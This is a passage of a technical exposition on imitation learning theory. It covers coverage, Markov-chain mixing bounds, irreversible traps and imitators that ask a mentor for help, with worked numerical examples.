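Coverage improves on the quadratic bound only if Cμ is smaller than H. If the learner can reach a state the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the εH² bound remains.

LOOP becomes a covered environment if a gust of wind puts the agent in s₂ with probability 0.01 at the end of every step, whatever the agent did. The expert is then in s₂ on 1% of steps after the first. A learner can be there at most 100% of the time, so C is at most 100 for every learner. A clone that always stays in s₂ disagrees with the expert on 1% of the expert's steps, so a held-out disagreement rate of 0.001 rules it out.

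With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.1H, which is far too pessimistic. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert only in s₂, where it stays by mistake a tenth of the time. Over a long episode, it spends 1.11% of steps in s₂, compared with the expert's 1%, so its actual coverage ratio is 1.11. With that ratio, the bound and the loss are both about 0.0011H. Like λ, the actual ratio depends on the trained policy, but a lower limit on how often the expert visits each state gives an upper limit on C before any training.

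### Easy, hard and in between

Spencer and colleagues use coverage to divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data. In the easy regime, the problem is realizable, so enough data brings ε to zero and the clone never leaves the expert's states. In the hard regime, the problem is misspecified and C is infinite. In the regime between them, which they call "Goldilocks", the learner can't copy the expert exactly but C is finite.

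With unlimited data, a learner that can represent the expert's policy perfectly is in the easy regime. The learner in the construction with the hidden recovery action can do this, but with only N episodes its error still grows quadratically with the horizon. Misspecification, where the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, is also common. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose sensors differ from human perception, so a car may not be able to reproduce what the driver did.

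When a policy must make errors, it matters which states it makes them in. In windy LOOP, suppose the policy class contains only two policies. Policy X always chooses a₁, while policy Y always goes back from s₂ but chooses the wrong action on 2% of its steps in s₁.

| | ε on the expert's states | ε on the policy's own states | Loss, H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.010 | 0.90 | 890 |
| Policy Y | 0.020 | 0.019 | 19 |

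Cloning selects X because X makes half as many mistakes as Y on the recordings. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), can correct this choice without asking the expert anything new. Its simplest version multiplies each recorded mistake by dᴸ(s)/dᴱ(s). The weighted error then equals the disagreement rate on the learner's own states, by the equality in the coverage proof. For X, a mistake in s₂ gets a weight of up to 100, so ALICE selects Y.

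dᴸ comes from the simulator, while dᴱ and the expert's actions come from the recordings. The weights and the policy depend on each other. One solution is to train a separate policy for each step, so that the earlier policies already determine where the learner will be. The other, which works like DAgger, is to run the current policy in the simulator, compute new weights, add the weighted examples to the earlier ones and train again. With separate policies, the gap is guaranteed to be at most μH(ε + γ), where ε is the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. Because these estimates can be unreasonably large, Spencer and colleagues often raise them to a power between 0 and 1.

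Reweighting can't help in a state that is absent from the recordings, because there are no examples there to reweight. The hard regime doesn't always require an interactive expert, although Spencer and colleagues conclude that it always does. In their own one-step environment, the expert never visits s₂, so C is infinite for any learner that slips, yet next-state matching can use a simulator to learn the way back. ALICE didn't beat cloning in any of their experiments, because their benchmarks were too easy.

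### When experts visit the states that mistakes lead to

A competent expert rarely visits the states that a clone's mistakes lead to. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) discusses this problem in the racing game where the cloned kart kept falling off the track. The clone failed three or four times a lap because the training data contained very few images from the edge of the road. It had not merely memorized the recordings, since its errors on held-out data were close to its training errors, and even a linear policy was adequate for the task.

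Coverage can come from the environment, as with the gust of wind, or from the expert's own slips. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) assumes that each action a demonstrator intends has a small probability δ of being replaced by a random one. In LOOP without wind, if every replacement is a wrong action, such an expert visits s₂ on roughly a fraction δ of its steps. The limit on C is then about 1/δ, so halving δ doubles the limit. A more skillful expert can therefore teach recovery less well, and a developer who discards clumsy demonstrations may also lose the examples of recovery they contain.

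The same paper's assumption does not imply that mistakes are recoverable, although the paper interprets it that way. If an expert slips over the edge in CLIFF, the recordings cover the bottom of the cliff but show no way out, so C is finite while μ is still about H.

Slips also cover only the states nearest the expert's usual path. An expert that slips on 1% of its steps makes three slips in a row about once in a million steps, so most datasets will lack any state that takes three consecutive mistakes to reach. A clone that has never seen the state after the first mistake may well make the next two immediately. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, therefore recommends checking data coverage, among other things, when an imitator fails, instead of blaming supervised learning itself.

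## Mixing: how quickly a mistake is forgotten

In some environments, the effects of a mistake wear off whichever policy is acting. Suppose the ditch beside the road is shallow, and a car in it gets back onto the road with probability 0.1 on each step, however it steers. Ten steps after falling in, the car is still in the ditch with probability 0.35. After 50 steps that probability is about 0.005, so the fall has almost no effect on where the car is.

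A policy and an environment together form a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The chain mixes if its state distribution depends less and less on the starting state over time. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) stress in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* that the speed of mixing depends on both the policy and the environment. The expert's chain and the learner's chain can therefore mix at different speeds in the same environment.

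### Distance, mixing time and contraction

The total variation distance between two state distributions p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states M:

TV(p, q) = max over M of |p(M) − q(M)| = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|.

TV(p, q) is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under p and q differ by at most TV(p, q). Some authors leave out the factor ½, which doubles every distance.

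The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain is within a set distance, usually 1/4, of its long-run distribution from every starting state. In the shallow ditch example, the expert's long-run distribution puts all its probability on the road. If the expert starts in the ditch, the distance from this distribution after t steps is 0.9ᵗ, which first drops below 1/4 at t = 14.

The contraction coefficient ρ describes a single step. Write P(x, ·) for the distribution of the next state from state x. Then

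ρ = max over x and y of TV(P(x, ·), P(y, ·)).

Checking pairs of single states is enough to cover all distributions. Suppose p and q are at distance d. They share 1 − d of their probability, and one step of the chain moves that part identically. The remaining d sits on different states, and we can match it up in pairs. After one step, the two next-state distributions for each pair are within ρ of each other, so the new distance between p and q is at most ρd.

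For a two-state chain that leaves the road with probability a and returns with probability b, the two next-state distributions are (1 − a, a) and (b, 1 − b), and ρ = |1 − a − b|. An expert who never leaves the road but may start in the shallow ditch has a = 0 and b = 0.1, so ρ = 0.9. A clone that leaves the road on 0.1% of its steps has a = 0.001 and the same b, so ρ = 0.899.

If ρ is below 1, the chain mixes, because the state distributions from any two starting points are within ρᵗ of each other after t steps. A chain can also mix when ρ = 1. In version B of the road, where a car takes ten steps to get back, a car that has just left and a car on the road have no next state in common, so ρ = 1, but an expert starting from either state is on the road ten steps later. For such chains, it is more useful to measure the contraction over m steps, ρₘ, which is 0 here for m = 10.

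### From disagreement to distance

Let dᴸₜ and dᴱₜ be the state distributions of the learner and the expert at step t, and let Δₜ be the total variation distance between them. Let Pᴸ and Pᴱ be the learner's and the expert's transition matrices. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability at most ε at each step, over states drawn from dᴱₜ, and the learner's chain has contraction coefficient ρ.

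1. Both start in the same way, so Δ₁ = 0.
2. The difference one step later is dᴸₜPᴸ − dᴱₜPᴱ. Adding and subtracting dᴱₜPᴸ splits it into (dᴸₜ − dᴱₜ)Pᴸ + dᴱₜ(Pᴸ − Pᴱ).
3. The term (dᴸₜ − dᴱₜ)Pᴸ is the old difference after one more step of the learner's chain, so it adds at most ρΔₜ to the distance. The term dᴱₜ(Pᴸ − Pᴱ) is the new difference. It starts from the expert's states and arises only where the two choose different actions, so it adds at most ε. Together, Δₜ₊₁ ≤ ρΔₜ + ε.
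4. Applying this repeatedly gives Δₜ ≤ ε(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻²), which is less than ε/(1 − ρ) however long the episode lasts.
5. At each step, the learner can lose reward by choosing a different action in the expert's states, which costs at most ε on average, or by being in different states, which costs at most Δₜ. Over H steps,

imitation gap ≤ Hε(1 + 1/(1 − ρ)).

The bound on the gap also holds if ε is only an average over the episode, because a disagreement at any step adds at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … to the sum of the distances.

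With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0.9, the gap is at most 11. The general bound εH² is 1,000, which equals the total reward available. For the clone in the shallow ditch, ρ is 0.899 and the bound is 10.9, close to the true loss of 9.8.

Without contraction, ρ is 1 and each new difference stays at full size. The distance can then grow as (t − 1)ε, and the gap can reach Hε + εH(H − 1)/2 = εH(H + 1)/2. Counting first disagreements gave the same quadratic formula.

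Mathematicians who study Markov chains proved inequalities like these for other purposes, such as estimating how much rounding errors or badly measured probabilities distort a model. *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients* (Seneta, 1988) showed that a change to the transition matrix moves the long-run distribution by at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the size of the change. *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains* (Mitrophanov, 2005) unrolled the difference between the original and changed chains' distributions at every step, including for chains with infinitely many states. A later survey of continuous-time chains, *The Arsenal of Perturbation Bounds for Finite Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Mitrophanov, 2024), makes the same distinction. A bound that grows linearly with time holds for every chain, while one that does not grow requires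 a unique long-run distribution and a known rate of convergence to it.

These inequalities measure the change in the state where it is largest, which makes them poorly suited to cloning. In LOOP, the clone that stays in s₂ always disagrees with the expert there, so this measure is at its maximum even though the clone errs on only 0.1% of the expert's steps. Step 3 avoids this problem by averaging over the expert's states.

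*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) also uses an average, in a bound on how far one policy update can shift the states the policy visits. The bound uses K − 1 in place of 1/(1 − ρ), where K is Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps a chain needs to reach a target state drawn from its own long-run distribution. This average is the same from every starting state. For the clone in the shallow ditch, K − 1 is exactly equal to 1/(1 − ρ), which is 9.9. But Zhang and Ross take the largest K of any policy, so one slowly mixing policy can make the bound loose even if it is neither the learner nor the expert.

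### The mirror version

Adding and subtracting dᴸₜPᴱ in step 2 instead gives

(dᴸₜ − dᴱₜ)Pᴱ + dᴸₜ(Pᴸ − Pᴱ).

Now the expert's chain shrinks the old difference, and new differences arise on the learner's states. The bound on the gap has the same form, but ε is the disagreement rate on the learner's states and ρ is a property of the expert's chain. Likewise, each form of the performance difference lemma combines one policy's states with the other policy's values.

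Cloning makes ε small on the expert's states, so its guarantee holds only if the clone's own chain contracts, which a developer can't check until the clone has been trained. DAgger works on the learner's states, so it's enough for the expert's chain to contract. The developer can check that before training anything, provided the expert is willing to start from unusual states.

Mitrophanov also proves that if the chain contracts only over m steps, the distance stays below mε/(1 − ρₘ). In version B, with m = 10 and ρₘ = 0, this gives 10ε. Using m > 1 can tighten the bound even when ρ is already below 1. Mitrophanov's example is a three-state model of an ion channel, a pore in a cell membrane, with ρ of about 0.999. If each state's next-state distribution changes by at most 0.0003, the bound on the distance is 0.3 with m = 1 and 0.034 with m = 50. The actual distance between the two long-run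 distributions is 0.007.

In *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek (2021) proves a result of the mirror form for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state. The learner practices in the environment by trial and error and receives an artificial reward of 1 whenever its state and action appear together in the recordings, and 0 otherwise. If it strays, it therefore gets no reward until it returns to a recorded state and does what the expert did there. If it misses the artificial reward on a fraction κ of its steps, its true reward per step falls short of the expert's by at most κ(1 + 4τ), where τ is the mixing time of the expert's chain.

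The proof divides the learner's run into stretches in which the learner acts as the expert would. During each stretch, its state distribution therefore approaches the expert's long-run distribution, wherever the stretch began. A stretch loses at most 4τ in total, however long it lasts, and a new one can begin only after a miss. With τ = 14 and κ = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.057 per step, about five times the 0.011 from the calculation with ρ = 0.9.

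The amount of data required by Ciosek's guarantee grows with the cube of the mixing time τ. For 10 states, a mixing time of 14 and a loss of at most 0.1 per step with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 2.2 billion recorded steps. This is far too many for the formula to be a practical guide, but the cubic growth shows how heavily the argument depends on mixing.

Ciosek assumes that both the expert and the learner can get from every state to every other. This excludes traps and means that the expert visits every state from time to time, so a long enough recording covers all of them and includes examples of recovery. The expert on the shallow-ditch road never falls into the ditch, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption, even though its chain contracts.

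### Fast mixing makes μ small

A contracting expert chain also limits the recoverability constant. Take one wrong action in any state and let the expert act from then on. The wrong action loses at most 1 on the step itself. It can lead to a completely different next state, at distance 1, so the following step also loses at most 1. After that the expert's chain shrinks the distance to ρ, ρ² and so on, and the loss on each step is no larger than the distance. Adding up,

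μ ≤ 1 + 1 + ρ + ρ² + … ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − ρ).

Ross and colleagues give the corresponding order of growth in a footnote, without this calculation, as 1/(1 − e^(−δ)) for a chain whose memory decays at rate δ. This is 1/(1 − ρ) with ρ = e^(−δ). In the shallow ditch, the bound on μ is 11. The true value approaches 10 in long episodes because a car that leaves the road spends an average of ten steps off it.

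Multiplying this bound on μ by Hε gives the mirror version again. The same argument works when the learner chooses the actions after the mistake. If the learner's chain is contracting, the learner-side recovery cost satisfies λ ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − ρ), and multiplying λ by Hε gives the original version.

A similar bound uses recovery times instead of ρ. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (Ortner, 2024) restates this bound, due to Cho and Meyer, and extends it to chains with states that the process leaves for good. Roughly, if the learner disagrees with the expert at most a fraction p of the time in every state, the long-run share of time spent in a given state changes, relative to its old value, by at most p times the longest average time to reach that state from any other. From the shallow ditch, reaching the road takes ten steps on average, so with p = 0.001 the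 share of time on the road falls by at most 1%, and the actual fall is 0.99%.

### A ring where nothing is forgotten

A small μ does not imply mixing. Imagine an agent that can step forward or wait on a ring of 12 places. Each step forward earns 1, waiting earns nothing, and the expert always steps forward. If the agent waits once and the expert then takes over, it will stay one place behind where it would have been without the wait. The state distributions with and without the wait never overlap again, so their distance stays at 1, and ρ is 1 over any number of steps. But the agent has lost only one reward, so μ = 1.

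The rewards don't have to be equal. If each place has its own reward for stepping forward, a delayed agent collects the same rewards in the same order, one step late. It misses only the last one, so the delay still reduces its total reward by at most 1. This argument doesn't apply to rewards for keeping to a timetable, such as the earlier reward for keeping level with a convoy.

If a clone waits with probability 0.001 on each step, the distance between its state distribution and the expert's grows to about 0.63 after 1,000 steps. The bound based on distances allows a loss of about 500, but the clone loses exactly 1 on average. The distance rises almost linearly at first, as the quadratic argument allows, but this growth does no harm. An experimenter who plotted only the distance would overestimate the harm done by the clone's mistakes. The same would happen with a language model whose algebra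 mistake stays in the text but does little harm.

Long-run averages on the ring are much more stable than the distribution at any one step. *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains* (Kirkland, Neumann and Sze, 2008) compares eight measures of how sensitive a chain's long-run distribution is. One of them, Seneta's 1/(1 − ρ), is infinite on the ring, but the measure that Kirkland and colleagues prove to be the smallest possible for total variation distance is finite. Their formula gives 3 for a ring of 12 places, so a policy that disagrees with the expert at most 0.1% of the time in every place shifts the long-run distribution by at most 0.003.

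Ortner measures the reward lost through a mistake using the bias span, the largest long-run advantage in total reward that one starting state has over another. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bias span is at most the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. On the ring of 12, this bound is 11, but the bias span is zero if every state gives the same reward. Like μ, the bias span is unaffected by differences between states that don't affect reward.

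### Slow mixing that mistakes do not cause

Riemer and colleagues measured mixing on tasks much larger than a two-state road. They joined seven Atari games into one long task that switched between games at random, and used agents that other researchers had trained to play each game well. They measured the return mixing time, the number of steps after which the average reward so far stays within a chosen tolerance of its long-run value. The formal definition takes the worst starting state, but the games have far too many states to try them all, so they averaged over a sample of starting states.

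This mixing time grew roughly in proportion to both the number of games and the time between switches. With seven games and 10,000 steps between switches, it was shorter than 70,000 steps only if the tolerance was above 30%. For a common research setup with six games and 50 million steps between switches, Riemer and colleagues extrapolated a mixing time of about five billion steps at a tolerance of 10%. They found the same linear growth when they switched among five simulated robot tasks.

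The mixing is slow because the games change slowly, on a schedule the agent can't influence. This doesn't imply that an error in Pong takes billions of steps to wear off, since two runs that differ by one missed ball are still in the same game at every step. The definition of ρ compares all pairs of states, including one in Pong and one in Breakout, but the argument for μ needs only pairs that two different actions can produce from the same state, and those are always in the same game. The measurements are therefore weak evidence about recovery within a game. Riemer and colleagues were studying why agents forget old tasks while learning new ones.

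### Fast mixing in the wrong place

A chain can also contract because the car always ends up in the ditch. In the two-state formula ρ = 1 − a − b, the probability a of leaving the road lowers ρ just as much as the probability b of getting back. In version C of the road, where the car never gets out of the ditch, the clone has a = ε and b = 0, so ρ = 1 − ε. This is below 1, so the chain mixes, but its long-run distribution puts all the probability on the ditch.

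The bound does not rule this out. The limit ε/(1 − ρ) is ε/ε = 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. The bound on the gap is H(1 + ε), slightly more than all the reward in the episode. A worse clone mixes even faster. One that leaves the road on half of its steps has ρ = 0.5 and a mixing time of two steps.

Changing only the chance of getting out of the ditch shows how the bound loses its force. Here H = 1,000 and the clone leaves the road on 0.1% of its steps:

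| Chance of getting out per step | ρ of the clone's chain | Long-run share of time in the ditch | Bound on the gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.899 | 1% | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 9% | 92 | 83 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 50% | 501 | 284 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 100% | 1,001 | 368 |

The gap is small only when 1 − ρ is much larger than ε, meaning that the car gets back at a much higher rate than it falls in. In the last two rows the two rates are similar, but you can't tell that from ρ alone. Much of the gap in those rows comes from replacing the finite sum in step 4 with its limit. The finite sum gives 369 in the last row, almost exactly the true loss.

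The same is true of the windy version of LOOP, where the gusts alone keep ρ at or below 0.99 for every policy. Policy X, which never goes back from s₂, has ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, so ε/(1 − ρ) is again 1. Policy Y has twice the ε but always goes back, so its ρ is about 0.02. Its bound over 1,000 steps is about 40, and its loss is 19. The bound is therefore lower for the better policy, but only because it combines ρ with ε.

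Version C is easier to judge from the expert's chain. An expert that starts on the road or in the ditch stays there, so the chain has two closed classes, sets of states that it never leaves once inside. If two experts start in different classes, the distance between their state distributions stays at 1 over any number of steps. The chain therefore doesn't contract, the mirror version falls back to the quadratic bound, and μ is H.

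The expert's recordings would not show any of this because they contain only the road. A chain estimated from them has a single state and appears to mix immediately. Finding the second class requires starting the expert in the ditch.

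## Irreversible states

If the expert is started in the ditch and doesn't get out, another policy still might. A trap is a state, or a set of states, that no policy can leave. The ditch in version C of the road is a trap, and a software agent that deletes the only copy of a file also enters one. An environment is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second. Its diameter D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair.

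### A small diameter makes μ small

μ is at most D + 1 if the environment is communicating, transitions and rewards are the same at every step, and the expert is optimal from every state, however many steps remain.

1. The expert is in state s with n steps left, and a wrong action takes it to another state s′. At worst, this step earns nothing.
2. From s′, one possible plan is to travel back to s by the fastest route and then do what the expert would have done there without the interruption, until time runs out. The trip takes τ steps, and the average of τ is at most D.
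3. This plan collects the same expected rewards as the uninterrupted expert, but 1 + τ steps late. It therefore misses the last 1 + τ rewards, each of which is at most 1. If the trip outlasts the episode, the plan loses at most n rewards, which is no more than 1 + τ.
4. An optimal expert does at least as well from s′ as this plan, so the wrong action loses at most 1 + D on average.

Version B of the road reaches this limit. A car that leaves the road passes through k − 1 places beside it before returning, the longest journey takes k − 1 steps, and μ = k. On the ring of 12 places, D is 11 but μ is only 1, because a delayed agent has no reason to catch up.

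The bound is useless if the diameter is longer than the episode. It also fails if the environment changes over time. If a shop closes for good at step 50, an agent that returns to its door at step 60 can no longer buy anything.

### Irreversible and unrecoverable

An irreversible mistake can lose little reward. Suppose an expert operates a machine in the left of two identical rooms and earns a reward of 1 for each step of work. A door leads to the right room and locks behind anyone who goes through. The right room is a trap by definition, and the diameter is infinite. But an expert who ends up there operates the other machine, so the mistake loses only the reward for the step spent walking, and μ = 1.

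A clone that goes through the door can still fail badly. The recordings show only the left room, so the clone may stand idle in the right one until the episode ends, which makes its learner-side recovery cost λ close to H. An interactive learner avoids this because the expert labels the right room too. However, μ would rise to H if only work in the left room earned reward, as with the reward for keeping level with a convoy.

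In the opposite case, the ditch has a ramp. The environment is then communicating and has a small diameter, but μ is still H if the expert stays in the ditch. Labels from this expert do not help, because a learner that copies them perfectly also stays there. This does not contradict the bound of D + 1, which assumes an optimal expert, because an expert who ignores the ramp is not optimal.

| | Small μ | Large μ |
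|---|---|---|
| Every state can be reached again | A road the car returns to after a few steps | A ditch with a ramp the expert does not use |
| Some states cannot be left | A one-way door into an equally good room | CLIFF |

### What one error costs beside a trap

Swamy and colleagues use CLIFF to show that the εH² bound for cloning is tight, with a learner that makes all its errors on the first step. With an average disagreement rate of ε = 0.001 on the expert's states and H = 100, its expected loss is about 10. A learner in version C of the road has the same average error rate, but its errors are spread evenly over the episode and its expected loss is 4.9, so a test that reports only the average error rate doesn't distinguish the two learners.

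Errors in the middle of the expert's own territory are enough for quadratic growth. Swamy and colleagues' Lemma 7, which gives a gap of order κH² for a classification error of κ, needs only two states. In s₁ the agent can stay or move to s₂, and in s₂ there is only one action, which keeps it there. Each step in s₂ loses one reward. The expert always stays in s₁, while the learner moves with probability ε on each step. As in version C of the road, its expected loss is of order εH² as long as εH is small. (Swamy and colleagues measure κ by adding up the differences in the probabilities of both actions, so κ = 2ε.)

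Nothing in this example is hidden from the learner. It makes all its mistakes in s₁, where the expert spends the whole episode, because no mistake is possible in s₂. With ε = 0.001 and H = 2,000, the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of about 0.0004 on its own states, less than half its rate on the expert's states, but it still loses about 1,135 of its 2,000 rewards. Having an interactive expert label s₂ would not reduce this loss.

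### Why questions during training don't help

Lemma 7 takes the error rate as given. In their paper on the limits of imitation, Rajaraman and colleagues study how far any learner can reduce it with N episodes. They prove that for every learner there is an environment with S states where the expected gap is at least of order SH²/N or H, whichever is smaller. This holds even if the learner can query the expert during all N episodes.

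Their environment is an earlier, simpler version of the one with the hidden recovery action. It differs in that no action leads out of the bad state b.

An interactive learner gains nothing from trying its own actions in this environment. If it departs from the expert's action, it enters b, and the rest of the episode contains no useful information. It learns the most from N episodes by following the expert throughout, which gives it the same data as N recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that cloning's gap is at most of order SH²/N when the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step. So in the worst case, DAgger can't improve on cloning by more than a constant factor.

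With 10 states, 10,000 episodes and so many actions that a guess is almost always wrong, the learner falls into state b with probability about 0.0003 per step. It loses about 1.5 rewards in an episode of 100 steps and about 134 in an episode of 1,000, so a horizon ten times longer makes the loss about 90 times larger.

This result depends on when the learner can question the expert. It can do so during the N training episodes but must act alone afterwards, so it guesses in any state it has not seen. If it could also question the expert in those states, it would never fall into b, and it would need only about 0.03 questions per 100-step episode.

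### An error rate that falls as 1/H

If the learner has to act alone, only a lower error rate can keep the loss from growing quadratically. In version C, the loss is about εH²/2, so it grows linearly if ε is c/H for some small constant c. The chance of falling into the ditch during an episode then stays near c, however long the episode is. To lose at most 1% of the total reward, the learner can err on at most one step in 5,000 if H = 100, and on at most one in 100,000 if H = 2,000. Keeping the loss constant would require ε to fall as 1/H².

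Whether a learner can reach such rates depends on why it errs. If it only lacks data, more recordings help. Cloning with a separate policy for each step has an error rate of order S/N, so N, the number of recordings, must grow in proportion to H. Each recording also gets longer, so doubling the horizon quadruples the number of steps the expert has to demonstrate.

In a misspecified problem, more data may not eliminate the learner's errors. A car whose sensors miss something the human driver sees may err on 0.1% of steps however much data it is trained on. If these errors can lead into a trap, the car loses nearly all the reward in very long episodes, as in version C.

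If a run has no final step, the target error rate can't be set from H, and the error rate has to fall during the run. Suppose a learner beside a trap errs with probability 1/(t + 1) on step t. It survives the first T steps with probability 1/(T + 1), so it eventually falls in. If it errs with probability 1/(t + 1)² instead, it has a 50% chance of never falling in. Both error rates shrink to zero, but only the second shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite.

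### Imitation in a world that never restarts

An agent that never restarts can't learn to avoid traps by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent sometimes restarts or that the environment is communicating. Other work judges the agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell succeeds, because no action there is better than any other. If the agent can ask a mentor before its first move, one question solves the problem.

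Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build an imitator that asks in this way. They compare the usual setting to a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Their imitator is a driver with only one car. The next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the demonstrator may choose actions at random. The imitator begins with a countable list of possible demonstrator policies, here called models, and a prior probability for each. The one assumption about the demonstrator is that its true policy is on the list. At each step, the imitator does the following:

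1. It updates the probability of each model, using only the actions that the demonstrator itself chose.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps those it takes seriously. A model stays if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
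4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If one model predicts left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and another predicts left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, the imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. It asks less as the models come to agree.

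Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. In CLIFF, the demonstrator steps over the edge with probability zero, so the minimum is also zero and the imitator never falls.

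Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator's policy converges to the demonstrator's, but convergence alone would not keep the imitator safe. They bound the sum of the cubes of its errors, which can be finite even when the sum of the errors is infinite, as with errors that shrink as t^(−0.4). The imitator is safe because it errs only by giving actions too little probability, and the probability it withholds goes to asking.

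The expected number of questions is also bounded. If the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities is at most B, the imitator asks at most B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) questions in expectation over T steps, a share of the steps that shrinks as T grows. But B is of order 1/(α³w), and α has to be well below w, so B can be very large. In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, an imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave for good if its choices clearly don't match their tastes. It has about half a million models, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. The formula gives a B of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, too large for the bound to be useful over a run of 32,768 steps. The imitator asked about 487 times on average over 20 runs, roughly once for every 25 recommendations, and no client ever left.

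### How often the imitator has to ask

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, describes a case where the imitator must ask very often. There are N equally likely models, one of them right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On most decisions, a single wrong model predicts a different action from all the others. On one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the right model predicts a different one. Because the models split N − 1 to 1 on every decision, the imitator has to ask each time. The number of questions therefore grows at least as fast as 1/w, and w could be extremely small for a detailed model of a person.

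Cohen agrees, and adds that the paper's bound is worse, growing as 1/w⁴ when α is set in proportion to w. But he considers the case unrealistic, because early on most wrong models would also mispredict ordinary choices, so each question would eliminate a large share of them.

Another participant in the discussion sketches a method that uses this. If the dangerous models have total prior probability m, and the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, about log(1/m) + m/w questions are enough. Christiano accepts the argument for such demonstrators, but thinks m/w could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

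### Traps that the demonstrator rarely enters

A demonstrator may also enter a trap, and some methods don't allow for this. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Kosoy that assumes the mentor takes only safe actions. If the mentor takes an unsafe action even once in a billion steps, the assumption is false, and the guarantee no longer limits how often the agent takes unsafe actions. A designer could allow for a small risk, but would need to know an upper bound on that risk in advance.

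Cohen and colleagues' imitator doesn't need this information, because α depends only on a guess about w. They prove that as an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, so does its probability under the imitator, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.05 and a run of only 100 steps, the bound on the imitator's probability drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about 10⁻⁹²⁰.

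For a trap that a single action can trigger, the algorithm gives a much better limit. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes any given action on its own with probability at most p, the demonstrator's probability of taking it. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, the chance that it asks and the demonstrator then chooses that action is θp. The total is at most (1 + θ)p, which is never more than 2p. If the demonstrator's risk of triggering the trap is at most one in a billion on every step, its risk over a million steps is at most 0.1%, and the imitator's is at most 0.2% plus the α/w chance of dropping the true model.

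This argument is weaker for traps that take many unusual choices to reach, because the factor of up to 2 can apply to each choice. After 30 such choices, the combined factor could exceed a billion. The factor for a single choice approaches 2 only when the imitator is asking almost all the time, so the danger is greatest early in the run.

All of these results require the true demonstrator to be on the list of models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice for choosing α.

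### Asking in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help when a state is unlike those it has asked about before, instead of when its models disagree. They build on a 2025 paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, which considers only how to avoid catastrophe. There, each action has some probability of avoiding disaster, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. As the run gets longer, the agent's extra risk over the whole run goes to zero, and it asks on a shrinking share of steps. The later paper extends this to total reward in a Markov decision process with traps and infinitely many states. The agent runs once for H steps, never sees a reward, and can ask the mentor for an action before it moves. Its regret compares its expected reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and acts alone, so it is the same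 quantity as the imitation gap.

Each state is a point in n-dimensional space. The central assumption, local generalization, bounds the effect of taking in state s the action the mentor would take in a nearby state s′. The total variation distance between the resulting distribution of next states and the one the mentor's own action in s would produce is at most L times the distance between s and s′.

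An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action at each step. The agent then checks the past states where it asked the mentor because the state was unfamiliar. If the mentor chose the proposed action in one of these states within a distance r of the current state, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor says. It also asks at random moments, about k times in all, to train the learning algorithm.

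The performance difference lemma shows why this works. Suppose the agent disagrees with the mentor M times on average during the run. Each time, the mentor chose the agent's action in some state within a distance r, so the wrong action changes the next-state distribution by at most Lr. It loses at most 1 on the step itself and, because the change may last for the rest of the run, at most HLr afterwards. The total loss is therefore at most

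M(1 + HLr).

Here 1 + HLr replaces μ. The environment may contain traps, and μ itself may be close to H, but the agent makes only mistakes that are unlikely to lead to a trap. Plaut and colleagues derive the same bound differently, by separating the loss due to worse states from the loss due to worse actions.

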